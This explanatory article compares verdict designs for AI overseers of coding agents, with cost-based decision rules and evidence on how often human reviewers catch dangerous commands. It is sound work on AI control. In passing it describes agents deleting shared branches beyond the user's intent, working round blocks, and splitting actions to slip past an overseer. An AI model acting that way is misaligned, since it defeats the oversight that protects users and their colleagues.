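# Designing the verdicts of an AI overseer, and how they affect safety

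## What an AI overseer's verdicts are

An AI overseer is a model that reviews each action another AI system proposes and returns a verdict before the action runs. The system under review, called the agent, is usually a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or send messages for a user. Developers put an overseer between the agent and its tools because nobody can read every command and some commands can't be undone. The simplest overseers have two verdicts, allow and block. Others can also ask the user, send the action back to the agent with advice or attach conditions. The set of verdicts an overseer can return is its verdict vocabulary.

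Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that writers often conflate "oversight" and "control". Their paper reserves "oversight" for governance and after-the-fact review, and calls a check that runs beforehand "control". By these definitions, an AI overseer is a form of control.

### One request and six possible verdicts

Anthropic, the maker of the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents did more than a user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes a case adapted from the log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Branches on the shared server may hold colleagues' work, unlike those on the user's own machine, which concern only that user. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old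 ones and issued a command to delete them.

Whether the deletion is harmful depends on which branches the user meant, and the command looks the same either way. If the overseer approves, the deletion runs at once, which is what a user who meant the server wanted. But a user who meant only their own machine has lost other people's work, and the verdict was a false approval, meaning the overseer let a harmful action run. If the overseer blocks the command, the branches survive, but for a user who meant the server the verdict is a false block, meaning the overseer stopped a legitimate action.

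An overseer that escalates passes the decision to a named person or a stronger model. Here the obvious choice is the user, who knows the answer. The deletion waits for a reply, and the outcome then depends largely on how carefully the user considers the request. Users may not consider it carefully, since Anthropic reports that they accept 93% of Claude Code's manual permission prompts. An overseer that abstains gives no judgement, so a preset default applies. Abstaining therefore deletes the branches, as approval would, if the default is "proceed", and has the same effect as a block if the default is "stop".

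A request for information postpones the verdict until someone or something has obtained a stated fact, such as whether the main code already contains the work on every listed branch. That fact would help the overseer judge how much the deletion would destroy, but not which branches the user meant, so the overseer may still not know what to do. Conditional approval, finally, is permission limited in scope, time or environment, or tied to a safeguard. The overseer might let the agent delete only local branches, or delete the server's branches once it has saved a copy. With a good backup, a mistaken deletion is mostly a nuisance, but this condition requires some check that the backup exists.

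### Rates and probabilities

If an overseer can only approve or block an action, two rates describe its errors. Anthropic uses the standard definitions. The false-negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions the overseer lets through, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of benign actions it blocks. A third verdict makes these rates harder to calculate, because a harmful action may be neither approved nor blocked.

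In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 proposed actions, 20 are harmful. The overseer approves 950, blocks 10 and passes 40 to a person. It decides 960 cases itself, so its coverage is 96% and its deferral rate, the share it passes on, is 4%. Three of the approved actions are harmful (false approvals), and one of the blocked actions is harmless (a false block). The overseer has therefore approved 3 of the 20 harmful actions, or 15%, and blocked 9, or 45%. The other 8, or 40%, are among the cases it passed on, so whether they are stopped depends on the person. The false approval rate also depends on the denominator, since the three false approvals are 15% of the harmful actions but only 0.3% of the approvals.

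Some overseers also attach a probability to their judgement. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event happens, so about one in ten of the actions rated 10% likely to be harmful should turn out to be harmful. A designer who wants every action rated above 10% to go to a person is relying on calibration. Some adjustable boundaries, though, are not based on a probability of harm. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built an overseer with the verdicts execute, ask and refuse, and gave its operator one number that moves the line between execute and ask. The number acts on the probability of the output "execute" relative to "ask". If "refuse" is the model's most probable output, the overseer refuses whatever the number is.

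### The five parts of a verdict

A verdict's name defines very little of how it works. A full specification covers what happens to the action, who decides next, what the agent is told, how widely and how long the verdict applies, and what happens if no verdict arrives.

An action can run, stop, wait or run in altered form. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a verdict called "transform". In its example, the software removes US social security numbers from an outgoing email before sending it. A verdict's name can mislead readers about what happens to the action. The overseer in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) has the verdicts allow, warn, block and review, and an action that gets a "warn" still runs.

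After a block, the agent often decides what to do next. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, the agent receives the reason for a block and may try something else. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable overseer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of seven denials, in which the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a different arrangement that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had built earlier, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over the chat service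 Slack.

An overseer's verdict may give the agent anything from one word to a set of instructions. The classifier Llama Guard 3 averaged three tokens (word fragments) per verdict when Chen and colleagues timed it, enough for "safe" or "unsafe" but not for a reason. Chen and colleagues' own overseer writes out a reason and, when the verdict is "ask", a question for the user. Strands passes the agent the reason for a denial but not the reason for an approval, as Strands Agents' *strands.interventions.actions* specifies. With each denial, Codex sends an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

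A verdict's scope and duration are easy to leave unspecified. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. For the branch deletion, session-wide approval would also cover later deletions that nobody has looked at. Prohibitions also have a duration. If a Claude Code user writes "don't push", the overseer enforces the prohibition until the user lifts it, rereading the conversation at every check to find it. Anthropic warns that the prohibition can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it.

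Overseers also time out, crash and return garbled output. Strands lets the programmer choose whether a failed check ends the whole run (the default), counts as a "proceed" verdict, or counts as a denial. AgentTrust returns "review" when a check fails, and Claude Code denies the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. If failure counts as approval, every failed check lets an action through unchecked, and an attacker who could overload the overseer's server could get harmful actions approved.

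Two systems can use the same word and differ on all five parts. In Safety Sentry, "ask" is a model's verdict on one proposed action, while in Claude Code it is a rule that a user writes in advance, for example for every command that begins with "git push". In dontAsk mode, which suits unattended automated runs, Claude Code denies any action that matches an "ask" rule.

- Safety Sentry holds the action until the user answers; Claude Code in dontAsk mode cancels it.
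- The user decides next in Safety Sentry. In dontAsk mode the agent has to manage without the action.
- Safety Sentry produces a question and a reason, whereas the dontAsk agent gets a refusal.
- Safety Sentry's verdict covers a single step. The rule covers every matching command for as long as it stays in the settings.
- If Safety Sentry's model returns nothing, the agent does not continue. The rule only compares text, so there is no model verdict to wait for.

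### Current vocabularies compared

The table sorts the verdicts from seven vocabularies by what each verdict does to the action. One vocabulary comes from *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The benchmark tests whether an overseer can tell useful steps from irrelevant and dangerous ones. Another comes from *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which defines a common set of verdicts for applications in which several agents work together.

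| System | The action runs | The action stops | The action waits for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier (Llama Guard) | safe | unsafe, if the surrounding software treats the label as a block | no such verdict |
| OSGuard, from Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | allowed | unrelated (off-task but harmless) and unsafe; both return feedback, with at most two retries | no such verdict |
| Safety Sentry, from Chen and colleagues | execute | refuse, with a reason | ask, with a reason and a question |
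| MAS-Guard, from Kachuee and colleagues | allow; reflection, which adds feedback for the agent | block | confirmation, until the user explicitly approves |
| Strands toolkit, from Strands Agents | proceed; transform, which edits the action first | deny, with a reason; guide, which cancels the action and returns advice for another try | confirm, unless the programmer has supplied the answer in advance |
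| Claude Code auto mode, from Anthropic | allow | block, with a reason or the name of the rule | no such verdict; prompts return after repeated blocks |
| Codex Auto-review, from OpenAI | approve | deny, with a rationale and instructions | no such verdict; the agent may stop and ask |

Verdicts with different labels can have the same effect. OSGuard has three labels but only two effects, since "unrelated" and "unsafe" both stop the action. The extra label may help someone diagnose an agent, but it doesn't give the overseer another way to handle a case. Similar verdicts can also have different effects. "Reflection" and "guide" both send the agent advice, but MAS-Guard's reflection does not block the action, while Strands' guide cancels a tool call before it runs. If the action is an irreversible deletion, blocking it matters more than the advice.

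The list is not exhaustive. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on when a robot should act, ask or refuse, cites an overseer for phone agents whose verdicts are execute, confirm and block. It also cites proposals that add abstaining or a separate verification step.

The branch deletion would also get different verdicts under Safety Sentry and Claude Code. Safety Sentry's labelling guide assigns "ask" if a necessary detail is missing, the target is ambiguous, the authority is unclear, nobody has checked the current state, or a single action is irreversible and consequential. The deletion arguably meets at least two of these conditions. Claude Code's overseer has no "ask" verdict, so Anthropic has it block the deletion, and any question to the user has to come from the agent afterwards. Safety Sentry's "ask" covers two situations that a designer might prefer to separate. In most of the listed cases, the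 overseer lacks a fact. In the last, the guide requires confirmation even when the action is authorized on paper, because a mistake would have serious consequences that couldn't be undone.

MAS-Guard produces its middle verdicts differently. Each of its safeguards reports only whether it found a violation, with a rationale, and the application's owner decides beforehand which violations lead to which verdict. A verdict of "confirmation" therefore reflects the owner's policy on that kind of violation, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model was unsure about the case.

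### When several safeguards disagree

An application may run several checks on one action, and they can return different verdicts. Kachuee and colleagues apply the most restrictive one, ranking verdicts from most to least restrictive as block, confirmation, reflection and allow. This rule is deterministic and needs no further model to resolve conflicts. Strands ranks its verdicts similarly, with deny first, then confirm, guide, transform and proceed.

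Under such a rule, adding a safeguard can make the combined verdict stricter but never looser. When safeguards tend to make the same mistakes, together they block fewer legitimate actions but miss more harmful ones. Suppose that each of five safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions. Together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, if their mistakes are independent, and only 1% if they always err on the same actions. If each misses 20% of harmful actions, together they miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, with independent mistakes and 20% with identical ones. MAS-Guard's three local checks look for different problems but run on the same underlying model, so they seem likely to share some blind spots.

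A less visible drawback of the ordering is that when one safeguard returns "confirmation" and another returns "block", the user is never asked, even if they could have cleared the matter up in a sentence. Claude Code lets the user's permission override some denials. The default rules that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog list the deletion of remote branches as a "soft" denial. Anthropic lets a user lift a soft denial by describing the exact action, but a general request such as "Clean up the repo" isn't enough.

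Each of these designs could have sent the branch deletion to a user who may approve it without reading the prompt, to a default that someone set months earlier, or back to the agent for another attempt, instead of straight to "run" or "stop". When does an added verdict reduce harm rather than just move the error elsewhere?

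## Choosing verdicts by the cost of errors

An added verdict is worth having if, in some cases, it leads to a smaller loss than every verdict the overseer already had. Checking this requires a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. Decision theorists put these numbers in a loss matrix, a table that gives the loss from each verdict in each possible state of the case. The overseer usually doesn't know the state, so for each verdict it multiplies the loss in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. The sum is the verdict's expected loss, and the rule is to return the verdict with the lowest expected loss.

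Suppose an overseer can only approve or block an action, and let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the cost of a false approval and B the cost of a false block. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Approving then has an expected cost of Lp and blocking has an expected cost of B(1 − p), which are equal at p = B/(L + B). With illustrative costs of L = 100 and B = 4, the overseer should block every action whose probability of harm is above 4/104, or about 3.8%. It will therefore block many actions that are almost certainly harmless. Both verdicts have an expected cost of about 3.85 at this threshold, and the better verdict has a lower expected cost at any other probability, so a third verdict can help most near the threshold.

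### Chow's reject option

Engineers who built machines to recognize printed characters and other patterns faced a similar choice decades ago. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to classify. In this literature, "reject" means declining to answer, not refusing an action. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) states the rule as rejecting a case if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold T. Rejected cases typically go to a slower procedure, such as classification by hand.

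*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the same rule in terms of costs. The classifier declines to answer if the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the confidence threshold T equals 1 − c. With two classes, this puts thresholds at c and 1 − c on the probability of "positive". In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier answers "positive" above 80%, answers "negative" below 20% and rejects in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. If c is above 0.5, the classifier never rejects, because the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

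This two-class version assigns both errors the same cost, which an overseer can't do. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derived separate thresholds for unequal costs and tested them on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes. For four of the seven sets of costs, the two thresholds came out in the wrong order, so rejecting a case was never worthwhile. Those four sets assigned a cost of 50 to a missed case of diabetes and 12.5 to a rejection. Doubling the error costs made rejection useful, but only for confidence scores between 0.20 and 0.25. When a missed case had a cost of 400, that range widened to 0.10–0.90. So a designer can evidently add a third verdict that the ideal rule never uses.

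### Yao's three-way decisions

In Chow's rule a rejection costs the same whatever the true state of the case. Asking a person about an action is different, because a question about a legitimate action only wastes time, while a question about a harmful one may end with the person approving it. Y. Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which *CATWAY* restates, allows for this. Accepting, deferring and rejecting (here in the sense of refusing) each have one cost for a legitimate action and another for a harmful one. Call these costs A, D and R, with + for legitimate and − for harmful. The theory then gives two thresholds for the probability that the action is legitimate:

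α = (A₋ − D₋) / [(A₋ − D₋) + (D₊ − A₊)]

β = (D₋ − R₋) / [(D₋ − R₋) + (R₊ − D₊)]

The rule accepts an action if the probability that it is legitimate is at least α, rejects it if that probability is at most β, and defers in between. It requires α to be larger than β, and deferring to be better than the wrong final decision but no better than the right one. In the first formula, A₋ − D₋ is how much better deferring is than accepting if the action is harmful, and D₊ − A₊ is how much worse it is if the action is legitimate. The larger the first difference is relative to the second, the surer the overseer must be that an action is legitimate before accepting it.

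### When a question is worth asking

A third verdict, "ask", lets the approve-or-block overseer send the action to a human reviewer. The interruption costs q = 1. The reviewer approves every legitimate action and stops a fraction h (the catch rate) of the harmful ones.

| Verdict | Cost if legitimate | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Ask | 1 | 1 + 100(1 − h) | 1 + 100(1 − h)p |
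| Block | 4 | 0 | 4(1 − p) |

With a perfect reviewer (h = 1), asking always costs 1. It costs less than approving when p is above 1%, and less than blocking when p is below 75%. Yao's formulas give the same limits in the form α = 0.99 and β = 0.25. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper on passing a classifier's doubtful cases to a reviewer, reports thresholds of 0.01 and 0.333 for similar costs of 100, 3 and 1. These thresholds apply to the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, so in the terms used here the reviewer gets every case with a probability of harm between 1% and about 67%.

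A reviewer who misses some harmful actions narrows the range, mostly from the top.

| Catch rate h | Asking is cheapest for p between | Lowest expected cost at p = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% and 75% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.1% and 21% | 1.38 |
| 75% | 1.3% and 10% | 1.96 |
| 50% | 2.0% and 5.6% | 2.92 |
| 30% | 3.3% and 4.1% | 3.69 |
| 26% or less | no value of p | 3.85 |

The upper limit falls from 75% to 21% when the catch rate drops by ten points, because asking about a probably harmful action, unlike blocking it, gives the reviewer a chance to let it through. Suppose the overseer judging the branch deletion thinks there is a 30% chance that the user meant only their own machine. Blocking has an expected cost of 2.8. The overseer should ask if the reviewer is perfect, since asking then has an expected cost of 1, but should block if the reviewer catches only 90% of harmful actions, which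 raises the expected cost of asking to 4.

The last row of the table follows from a general condition. Asking is cheaper than approving if p is above q/(Lh), and cheaper than blocking if p is below (B − q)/(B + L(1 − h)). Some values of p satisfy both only if the first limit is lower than the second. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

h > q(1/L + 1/B)

which here is 1/100 + 1/4, or 26%. Below that catch rate asking is never the cheapest verdict, however unsure the overseer is.

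The condition depends much more on B, the cost of a false block, than on L, the cost of a false approval. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, the required catch rate would hardly change, at 25.1%. If B were 40 instead of 4, it would fall to 3.5%. Asking a human helps by letting through legitimate actions that the overseer would otherwise have to block, so it is worth little where false blocks cost little. People usually defend human review by pointing to the severity of the possible harm, but an overseer that can block can already prevent that harm without asking.

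Real reviewers also refuse some legitimate actions. If they refuse a fraction f of them, the condition becomes h − f > 26%. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts overall. For a user who accepted prompts at that rate regardless of their content, h and f would both be 7%, and asking would have no benefit, however small the burden of asking. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether real users behave this way. That requires measured catch rates, which the next section covers.

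### What the ideal decider takes for granted

An extra verdict can't raise an ideal decider's expected cost, because the decider chooses it only when its expected cost is the lowest. This argument assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, the costs are known, the next decider has known quality and unlimited time, and the agent behaves the same whatever verdicts it receives. If any of these assumptions fails, the overseer may choose the new verdict when an old one would have been better.

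Fumera and colleagues point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. They argue that no single threshold gives the best rule if the estimates are distorted, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. In their test on remote-sensing images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at the rejection rates they compared, up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the test data, which favours the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

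*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) analyses an agent that either acts on its own prediction or hands the task to a person. It shows that if the agent's confidence is off by a constant amount, expected cost rises with the size of the error. Small errors matter a great deal when the lower threshold is 1%. If an overseer gives an action a 0.5% chance of harm when the true chance is 3%, it will approve the action at an expected cost of 3, although asking a perfect reviewer would have cost 1. Checking calibration at this level takes a lot of labelled data, because 1,000 actions correctly rated at 1% contain only about ten harmful ones.

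The costs can be as hard to obtain as the probabilities. Franc and colleagues note that it is difficult to assign a cost to a rejection when it is measured in different units from the errors. For example, a question might take a minute of a user's time, while an error might destroy a colleague's work. They study two alternatives. A designer can cap the average cost of errors among the cases the classifier settles and maximize the share it settles, or fix that share and minimize the cost of errors. Both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected cost of the best answer. The designer therefore doesn't have to assign a cost to a question, but the resulting threshold still implies one.

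Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose answers become less reliable as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold depends on the load. A reviewer may also have time for only a fixed number of cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that the overseer should then pass on the cases with the largest expected saving. In the example with a perfect reviewer, asking saves 2.85 at a 3.8% probability of harm but only 1 at 50%, where blocking would have cost 2. The overseer should therefore give priority to actions that are probably fine over those with a probability of harm near 50%. The cost of a whole stream of actions, which a later section works out, depends heavily on how many such cases there are.

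Finally, the formulas treat p as a fixed property of the action. But a blocked agent may try another route, and an agent that has learned that small deletions pass without a question could split a large deletion into small ones. The probability that the next action causes harm then depends on the last verdict, and a loss matrix for single actions doesn't include this effect.

### CATWAY, a test with language models

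*CATWAY*, by Erik Derner, applies this theory to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Derner classifies an instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe (which includes instructions from someone without the authority to give them). The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, at the following costs.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
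|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are Derner's stated preferences, not measurements of harm or of anyone's time, and they determine the whole decision rule. The robot executes if P(clear) > 5 P(ambiguous) + 2 P(infeasible) + 18 P(unsafe), where P is the probability of each label. It refuses if 4 P(infeasible) + 5 P(unsafe) > 3. If neither condition holds, it asks.

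When only two conditions are possible, the rule reduces to Yao's thresholds. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability of "clear" is above 94.7% (18/19), refuses below 40%, and asks in between. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it above 83.3% (5/6) and otherwise asks. It never refuses, because asking always has a lower expected loss. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, the robot therefore executes it when the alternative is "ambiguous" but asks when the alternative is "unsafe", so a single confidence score of 90% would not be enough to choose the verdict.

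The cost of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction includes the risk that the person confirms it and the robot executes it. It corresponds to a question that costs 1 and a person who confirms one in 20 unsafe instructions, a catch rate of 95%. With these costs, the condition on h requires only 30%. Derner observes that raising the cost of an unsafe execution makes the robot ask more but not refuse more. That holds only if the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction stays at 2. If the cost of an unsafe execution rose to 100 and the person still confirmed one in 20, asking would cost 6, and the robot would also refuse more often.

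#### Test design

The rule needs a probability for each condition. Derner has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, turns the ten votes and three ratings into probabilities. Each decision takes eleven model calls. Derner fitted the regression on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for three tests:

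- 441 other household instructions
- 181 instructions in two new domains, a factory work cell and an indoor delivery robot
- 198 smart-home instructions from TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by other researchers that contains no unsafe instructions

The tests ran three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B) with and without a reasoning step, for six configurations in total. They compared decisions about written instructions, and no robot carried out the instructions.

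Three of the baselines use the model without labelled data. With the direct prompt, the model chooses one of the three actions, and the cost-aware prompt also includes the loss matrix. The unguarded agent writes a plan for the robot, and Derner reads the decision from its first step. Other baselines learn from the same 432 instructions as CATWAY. One is a threshold rule similar to Chow's, which acts on the most probable condition if its probability is high enough and otherwise asks. Another, the conformal set rule, keeps a set of plausible conditions and asks when those conditions call for different actions. The table gives the average cost per instruction over the six configurations.

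| Method | Household | New domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Ten votes alone, same cost rule | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Chow-style threshold | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Conformal set rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

#### Results at home and in new domains

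On household instructions, *CATWAY* had a significantly lower error cost than each of the three baselines without labelled data in all six configurations (18 comparisons). It asked the user a question on about 29% of the household instructions and executed 72% of the clear ones, while the direct prompt asked on 23% and executed 92% of the clear ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on accepting that a needless question is one-twentieth as bad as an unsafe execution.

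CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, a total of 852 decisions. The conformal set rule also executed none, and the cost-aware prompt executed four before any clarification. Derner finds that the difference between four and none could easily be due to chance. The evidence for lower cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence for greater safety.

CATWAY's advantage shrank outside the household domain. It had a significantly lower cost in 9 of 18 comparisons in the new domains and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, and never a significantly higher one. Against the cost-aware prompt alone, its cost was significantly lower in only two of six comparisons in each setting, and it used eleven model calls to the prompt's one. Its cost did not differ significantly from that of the conformal rule or the Chow-style threshold in either setting. Every method had lower costs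 in the new domains, partly because those instructions were easier for the models to classify, so this doesn't mean that CATWAY improved there. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants by a rule that used only household calibration data, but defined the variants and the rule after seeing test results.

#### Why a unanimous vote makes the thresholds useless

Most of the benefit over the votes alone came from two configurations, and the reason matters for any overseer that gets its confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly. The ten answers were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the configuration. A unanimous "clear" vote can't be treated as 100% certain, since the model is sometimes wrong, so the vote-only version adds a small constant ν to the count of every condition. This makes the probability of "clear" (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν). Derner fits ν to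 the calibration data. Every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote then gets the same probability, so the thresholds can't separate them. The robot executes all of them if ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417) and asks about all of them otherwise.

For Gemma without reasoning, the fitted value was 0.447, so the vote-only version never executed a clear instruction. This caution did little harm on household instructions, because 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new domains, all 42 were right, so every question was unnecessary, and the average cost was 0.271, against 0.094 for the direct prompt. With a fitted value of 0.398, one step lower on Derner's grid, the average cost would have been 0.039. Between those two values, the estimated probability of "clear" changes only from 88.6% to 89.7%. Haiku without reasoning had the same problem. CATWAY avoids it because the ratings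 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk still vary when the votes don't.

#### Other costs

Since the losses are preferences, Derner recomputed the decisions under ten other matrices. CATWAY's average loss in the new domains stayed between 0.050 and 0.091 as the loss for an unsafe execution ranged from 5 to 100. On household instructions and in the new domains, CATWAY still had a lower loss than the three baselines that use no labelled data in most configurations under every matrix. Results on TRUST-NAV were less stable. When the losses for asking were halved, the cost-aware prompt did better than CATWAY there, at 0.112 against 0.159, even though the prompt's decisions still reflected the original losses. Derner has not yet asked the operators of a real work cell what matrix they would choose.

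## Abstaining and escalating to a person

An overseer that abstains or escalates leaves the case unsettled, and researchers often use one word for both. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a paper on when automated ranking systems should hold back, distinguishes them. An abstention usually triggers a default, while a deferral (escalation) typically sends the decision to a human expert. Methods for learning when to defer explicitly model how well that expert performs.

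In a loss matrix, abstaining has the same loss as the verdict that matches the default, so an ideal decider gains nothing from being able to abstain. Escalating has its own losses, which depend on how good the next decider is.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "abstention" for something more active. *Designing for Doubt* proposes an "informed abstention" that holds the agent's next action, identifies what is missing and leads to a question, one limited check or a handoff. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and scored 75–92% for usability on authorized ones. In the terms used here, the proposal combines a request for information with escalation and leaves nothing to a silent default.

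### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

If abstaining only duplicates an existing verdict, adding it should not change how cases end. Scottish criminal courts offer a way to check this with people. Until 2026, a jury could find the accused guilty, not guilty or not proven, and the last two had the same legal effect. "Not proven" resembled an "abstain" verdict that lets an action proceed by default, because the accused went free without the jury having to call them not guilty.

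For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, researchers showed 64 mock juries a film of either a rape trial or an assault trial. Half the juries could choose between two verdicts and half between three. The researchers made the evidence finely balanced, and they asked each of the 863 jurors for a personal view before and after the jury deliberated.

| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
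|---|---|---|
| Jurors favouring guilty before deliberation | 38% | 28% |
| Jurors favouring guilty after deliberation | 31% | 22% |
| Juries that convicted | 3 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Juries that acquitted | 24 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Juries that reached no verdict | 5 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

When jurors could choose "not proven", fewer favoured "guilty" and fewer favoured "not guilty". After deliberation, 65% of the jurors with this option favoured "not proven" and 14% "not guilty", and 24 of their juries' 26 acquittals were "not proven". The lower support for "guilty" was statistically significant across all jurors, but when the Scottish Government researchers analysed the two trials separately, the difference after deliberation was significant only for the assault trial. Juries with and without the third verdict convicted at similar rates, though with 64 juries the researchers could detect only a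 large effect.

In *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024) pooled 1,778 verdicts that individual jurors gave before any deliberation in ten mock trials. They estimate that adding a third verdict lowers the odds of a conviction by about 40%. In the raw totals, 39% of jurors choosing between two verdicts convicted, compared with 29% of those choosing among three. The conviction rate was lower with three verdicts in nine of the ten trials. Nearly half of the verdicts come from the Scottish Government study, so the analysis is only partly independent of it.

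Jackson and colleagues suggest that a legally redundant option may change verdicts because jurors use it as a compromise, or because the word "proven" directs their attention to weaknesses in the prosecution's case. In one experiment they review, jurors who could choose only between "proven" and "not proven" convicted about as often as jurors with all three Scottish verdicts, and less often than jurors choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty". This supports the second explanation, since the wording seems to have mattered more than the number of options in that experiment.

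Jurors also had to work out for themselves what "not proven" meant. Neither statute nor case law defined it. The Scottish Government researchers note that, according to the standard text on Scottish criminal procedure, juries should not be told what it means. Many of the mock jurors took it to mean that the accused was probably guilty but that the prosecution had not proved it. Some wrongly believed that a court could retry the accused after "not proven" but not after "not guilty".

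The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026. Justice Secretary Angela Constance's reasons, given in the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, were that people widely misunderstood the verdict, that it denied complainers closure and that it could stigmatise the accused. Days before the change, the Law Society of Scotland still had significant concerns about removing the verdict, which it set out in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*. The Act also raised the majority needed for a conviction from 8 of 15 jurors to 10, so comparing conviction rates before and after 2026 will not isolate the effect of the third verdict.

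Language models may not react to an extra option as jurors do (a later section covers the experiments). If they do, adding an "abstain" verdict will turn some blocks into approvals if it defaults to "proceed", or some approvals into blocks if it defaults to "stop". A designer who only wants a record of the overseer's doubts can leave out "abstain" and log a probability with each verdict.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

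Escalation avoids the arbitrary default, but it relies on whoever answers. The largest measurement of how well people answer escalations from coding agents is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

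The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, the overseer in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
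| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The top row shows how escalating could have been less safe than blocking. If the classifier had passed those 937 commands to the testers, and the testers had answered as they did, 800 would have run. The second row shows that the testers would have added little as a further check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' own catch rate of 13.6% is also well below the 26% that made asking worthwhile in the previous section's example.

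The testers did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, and a later section covers its medical counterpart. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as by working faster.

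Data from ordinary use also suggest that many people stop reading the requests they approve. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. It doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan, since they may reject one just because it isn't what they wanted.

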